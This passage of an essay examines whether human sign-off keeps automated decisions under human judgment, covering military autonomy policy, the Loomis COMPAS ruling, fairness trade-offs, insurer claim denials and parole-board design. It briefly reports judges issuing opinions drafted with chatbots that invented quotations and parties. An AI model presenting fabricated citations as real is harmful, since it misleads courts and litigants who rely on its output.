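SB 1120 requires the person who makes the decision to hold a licence, so a clerk with no medical training could not make it, however attentively she read the file. A licence is evidence that the person can judge the case, and it gives her something to lose if she judges it carelessly, which Schmitz and Bryson think an accountable person must have. Parole boards often require less of their members. SB 1120 also treats a mistaken refusal as especially serious, since its ban on software mentions denying care but not approving it.

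### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human being to approve each attack, although people often describe it that way. Nor does it prohibit autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before use.

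A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment by deciding to launch a weapon in a certain area for a certain time, without knowing whom it will attack. This may be enough to make the commander answerable, but it would not satisfy Heyns, who wanted a human being to decide about each life. The directive is also an internal policy, which the department can change without asking Congress.

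International commitments are weaker still. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

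Two years earlier, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The commitment Bessent described would cover far more decisions but would require less of the people concerned, because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds has been involved in the decision, whether or not she has judged anything.

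## Does human sign-off keep the judgment human?

In human sign-off, a system proposes a decision and a person must approve it. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is giving this kind of sign-off, and courts, insurers and public offices mostly rely on the same arrangement to keep their decisions human. A parole board member who signs a proposal has judged the case if she considered whether the prisoner should be released and would have rejected the proposal had she found it wrong. If she would have signed whatever the system proposed, she has only ratified it.

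A reviewer who accepts 99 out of 100 of an automated system's proposals may have thought hard about each one and found the system reliable, or she may have stopped reading. Her signature looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to know how long she had with each file and what consequences she would have faced for rejecting a proposal.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the trial judge received a background report that included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis was rated high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned this at sentencing,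 and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis got six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. He could not check how it was calculated, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the method secret. He also objected that the score described groups of people rather than him, and that it took account of his sex. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the report's 21 questions and answers about his past, such as how often police had arrested him, and that a judge who weighed the score along with everything else would still be giving an individual sentence. It also reasoned that because men reoffend more often than women, ignoring sex would make the scores less accurate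 for both.

The court did limit how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and may not let it settle whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must warn that the calculation is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some researchers have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The report must also warn that the developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing, so this last warning would not help a prisoner seeking parole.

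A judge can meet the demand for independent reasons while merely ratifying the score instead of judging the case. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so a judge who simply followed the score could nearly always find something in the defendant's record to support the result and cite that as an independent reason.

In Loomis's case the court was satisfied because the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score. He may have been right, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, and a judge defending a sentence has a motive to give this answer.

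Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider the score but may not rely on it. This distinction is hard to apply, because considering the score is pointless if it can never change a sentence, and when it does change one, the judge has relied on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Yet she reported that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and that the court had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief. A trial judge with a list of warnings is unlikely to know more about the tool than the justices did.

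### Two measures of fairness

The warning about race refers to a dispute that no judge could settle at a sentencing hearing. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, reporters examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored before trial. They checked who faced a new charge within two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
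|---|---|---|
| **Did not reoffend, but had scored medium or high** | 45% | 23% |
| **Reoffended, but had scored low** | 28% | 48% |
| **Of those who scored medium or high, share who reoffended** | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant much the same thing for both groups, as the last row suggests.

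Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect tool cannot equalise all three rows when two groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend and PPV the share of those flagged as risky who do so. Let FPR be the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom it misses. Then

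FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that catches the same share of reoffenders in each, and whose flags are right equally often, must wrongly flag different shares of the non-reoffenders. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 510 reoffend, it flags 306 of them and 204 others, who make up 42% of the 490 non-reoffenders. In a group of 1,000 where 390 reoffend, it flags 234 of them and 156 others, who make up 26% of the 610 non-reoffenders. These reoffending rates, 51% and 39%, are the rates for black and white defendants in the Broward data.

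*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's method had inflated the reoffending rates, but that the racial gap in wrongful flags survived the correction. More fundamentally, the data record arrests, not crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a tool that accurately predicts biased arrests does not accurately predict crime. They find that regression models such as COMPAS increase the racial bias already in the data, and that correcting for it can improve predictions of violent crime. If so, the trade-off between fairness and public safety is less severe than many researchers have assumed, though records of violent crime also depend on the police.

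A judge who reads the warning can do little about this. She cannot tell whether a black defendant's score of 8 should be a 6. If she lowered every black defendant's score by two points, she would be adopting a policy without the evidence to choose one. The tool's designers had already chosen which kind of fairness it would have, and signing off on the score does not make that judgment hers.

### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

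Doctors at the American insurer Cigna apparently had much less to go on than a sentencing judge, who at least has a hearing. In 2023 ProPublica reported that a Cigna system called PxDx flagged claims for tests or procedures that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without seeing patients' records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that fifty refusals took ten seconds.

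Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* gives the totals from ProPublica's report, which Cigna disputes. According to the report, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes a claim.

If the report is right, these doctors were ratifying decisions already made. Cigna might say that some refusals need no medical judgment, because a policy either covers a test for a certain diagnosis or does not, and any person or machine may check which. If so, the doctor's signature only makes it look as though a doctor considered the patient. Regulators told ProPublica they expected a doctor to actually do so.

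The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns staff who could look at a patient's case but allegedly had little freedom to act on what they saw. The tool estimates how much care a patient needs after leaving hospital and gives a target discharge date. Gene Lokken, who was 91, fractured his leg and ankle in a fall at home, and his doctor recommended physical therapy. His estate and those of other customers of the company's Medicare Advantage plans are suing. These plans are private insurance that older Americans can choose instead of the standard public programme. The estates allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, that UnitedHealth knows this, and that it still set targets to limit how far employees could depart from the tool's predictions (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

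Managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, according to an investigation by the health news site STAT, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. For a projected stay of 20 days, that leaves a margin of about five hours. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide".

In their 2023 complaint, the plaintiffs base the 90% figure on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure does not show that nine refusals in ten were wrong. It would still be alarming if appeal reviewers nearly always disagreed with the first decision.

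No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The plaintiffs say their policies promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians, so a court may have to decide whether a physician's approval of a prediction fulfils that promise. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In August the two sides were still arguing about the pleadings, with the families opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’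 Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026).

### Automation bias and the crumple zone

People with the time and freedom to reach their own judgment may still just approve the system's output. Psychologists call the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily "automation bias". A person may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence in front of her.

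Experience reduces the tendency to follow automated suggestions but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%. Warnings may not help much, since Susienka cites evidence that AI recommendations strongly influence practitioners even when they generally know the system's limitations. She adds that COMPAS has often become a stand-alone tool, although nobody intended this.

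Most of the bail judges who overrode a score did worse than the algorithm, so telling people to trust the machine less would not solve the problem. A good overseer has to override the system when it is wrong and only then, and people seem to be poor at telling when it is wrong.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 such policies and found that they require a kind of oversight that, according to the evidence, people cannot provide. He argues that these policies do harm because they make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and let agencies and developers shift responsibility to its operators. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before submitting the plan to democratic review.

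A critic could object that nobody demands such evidence from unaided officials, who also make many mistakes. Green's rule could keep out a system that would make better decisions than they do. But an agency can often get the evidence from a randomised trial like the one in Dane County.

The operator can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, although she had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, but Elish emphasised that automation had left pilots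 with less practice at flying by hand, and that these pilots suddenly had to do so in confusing conditions.

In a crumple zone, somebody takes the blame, but it is the wrong person, or at least not the only one who deserves it. This is the opposite of what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, where responsibility gets lost. A parole board member with thirty seconds per file would be in a crumple zone if she signed a man's release and he went on to kill someone. She would deserve some blame, since she could have protested or resigned, but the officials who gave her thirty seconds would deserve more.

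### Judges who sign other people's drafts

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law against diversity programmes. The Washington Times (2025) reported that his order named parties who did not exist and cited declarations that were not part of the case, and that he withdrew it three days later. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases. In October both judges told Senator Chuck Grassley in letters that their staff had used AI. A law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT, and the drafts were issued before the usual checks.

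These errors were easy to find, because anyone who looked up the quotations would have seen that they were false. Even so, the New Jersey errors came to light only when lawyers tried to cite the opinion in another case, according to Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of such incidents. A draft that cited real cases but weighed the arguments badly would be much harder to detect. *Phillips v. Parlade* shows that a litigant who suspects a judge merely signed a draft cannot find out by suing the judge.

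Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* reports on a survey of 112 federal judges by researchers at Northwestern University, in which 60% had used at least one AI tool and about 22% used one weekly or daily. The sample is small, and the figures do not distinguish using AI to search a long record from asking it for a ruling, so they do not show how much judgment these judges delegate.

Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, and Charlotin sees the AI cases as part of an old debate about how much drafting judges should leave to others. But a clerk can explain why she wrote a paragraph, and may lose her job if she makes up a case. When a clerk passes on a chatbot's draft, the judge may think he is relying on the clerk's work when nobody has done it. Scott Schlegel, a state appeals judge in Louisiana who helps train others to use AI, told Axios that judges need to be more careful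 than lawyers: "When we sign an order, if there's something wrong in it, that's the law."

### Tracking and tracing

If a signature is not enough, we need some other account of what keeps a decision under human control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They count the people and institutions around a machine as part of the system:

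1. **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do, and who understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Louisiana's rule about risk scores fails the tracking condition. Calvin Alexander's disabilities were surely relevant to whether he was dangerous, but the arrangement could not respond to them once his score was moderate. The rule may still meet the tracing condition, since the legislators knew what effect a moderate score would have and knew that voters could hold them to account.

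Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons are relevant. If UnitedHealth's managers did set the alleged 1% target to save money, a system that kept every stay within it would respond very well to their reasons. To say that it fails the condition, we have to hold that the patient's medical needs should have counted for more. The two conditions help locate a failure of control, but we still have to make a moral judgment about what the system is for.

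Neither condition requires anyone to approve each decision. A fully automated parole system could meet both if it responded to everything that ought to matter and its designers understood it and were accountable for it. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) raises a related worry that people calling for human involvement in the use of weapons have focused on control and neglected whether anyone exercises judgment about an attack.

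Torrecilla Pinero therefore supplements tracking and tracing with an account of what must remain human where dignity is at stake. The article derives four rules for institutions from its five axioms: non-delegability, contestability, reversibility and subsidiarity. In their usual senses, they would apply to a parole board like this:

| Rule | What the board would have to do |
|---|---|
| **Non-delegability** | Have a person settle whether each prisoner goes home |
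| **Contestability** | Let the prisoner challenge the score and the verdict before someone who can change them |
| **Reversibility** | Be able to undo a decision, and to stop using the system |
| **Subsidiarity** | Leave the decision with the people closest to the case if they can make it well |

Only non-delegability depends on the disputed claim that judging is personal by its nature. Someone willing to let an accurate machine decide could still want prisoners to be able to challenge its mistakes. Reversibility is hard to achieve, because releasing a man next year does not give him back the year he spent in prison, and a board can stop using a system only if its members still know how to decide cases without it. Subsidiarity, an idea from Catholic social teaching, counts against what Louisiana's legislature did. That objection does not depend on the machine, since it would also apply to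 a law that used no score but barred whole classes of prisoners from a hearing.

### Five tests for a parole board

Suppose a board handles 10,000 cases a year, and a system proposes an outcome in each. Five practical tests would help show whether the board's members judge the cases themselves or just approve the system's proposals.

They need time. At the average pace ProPublica reported for Cigna, one person could sign all 10,000 proposals in three hours and twenty minutes. If a member instead spends 45 minutes reading each file and listening to the prisoner, the work takes 7,500 hours. That would occupy five members for a year at 1,500 hours each, or fifteen if three members have to hear every case. If a state requires the time but doesn't fund the members, cases will back up, and some prisoners who should be released will stay in prison while they wait.

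They also need access to the file, not only a score and a summary, and they have to know what the score leaves out. Giving them the file means letting more people see medical records and victims' statements. Knowing what the score leaves out may mean giving up commercial tools whose makers keep the calculation secret, and paying to develop one, as Louisiana did. A member could write down a provisional view before she sees the score, so that it does not influence how she reads the whole file. This takes a few minutes per case, and some members will then stick to a first impression that is less accurate than the score.

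Members must be able to depart from the proposal without penalty. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and encourages them to override it when they do. That is better than a target of staying within 1%, unless managers start to treat 10% as a quota. But penalties can also come from outside. If a member rejects a high score and the man she releases kills someone, newspapers will blame her, whereas nobody is likely to write about a man she wrongly kept in prison because of his score. The board would have to defend her publicly if her decision was reasonable. The main drawback of this freedom is lost accuracy, since members may use it as badly as most of those bail judges did.

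Giving reasons in her own words forces a member to connect the verdict with this prisoner, and it gives him something to challenge. At twenty minutes a case, this adds more than 3,300 hours a year, about the work of two more members, and will probably lead to more appeals. Written reasons are also weaker evidence than they used to be that the member made the judgment herself, because a language model can produce good ones for any verdict. A better check is to have the member explain the decision to the prisoner in person and answer his questions.

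The board should keep a record of departures from the system's proposals, including the proposal, the member's provisional view, the final decision and what happened afterwards. This takes fairly little work, but managers could use the record to punish members who depart often. It is also hard to interpret, since a member who never departs may simply have a good system. The board could test whether members are checking the proposals by occasionally planting an error, such as another prisoner's score, and seeing who notices. Staff would have to correct the file before the decision took effect, and members might resent the test.

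With one member per case, reading, hearing and giving reasons would take nearly 11,000 hours a year. A state that cannot fund this might concentrate on refusals, much as California's SB 1120 concentrates on denials of care. If the system proposed releasing 4,000 prisoners and refusing 6,000, fully considering the refusals would take 6,500 hours. Members would approve most of the releases without full consideration, which is a risk to the public and may be unfair to victims who also want a hearing. The state should say so openly and not put a member's signature on those decisions as if she had considered them.
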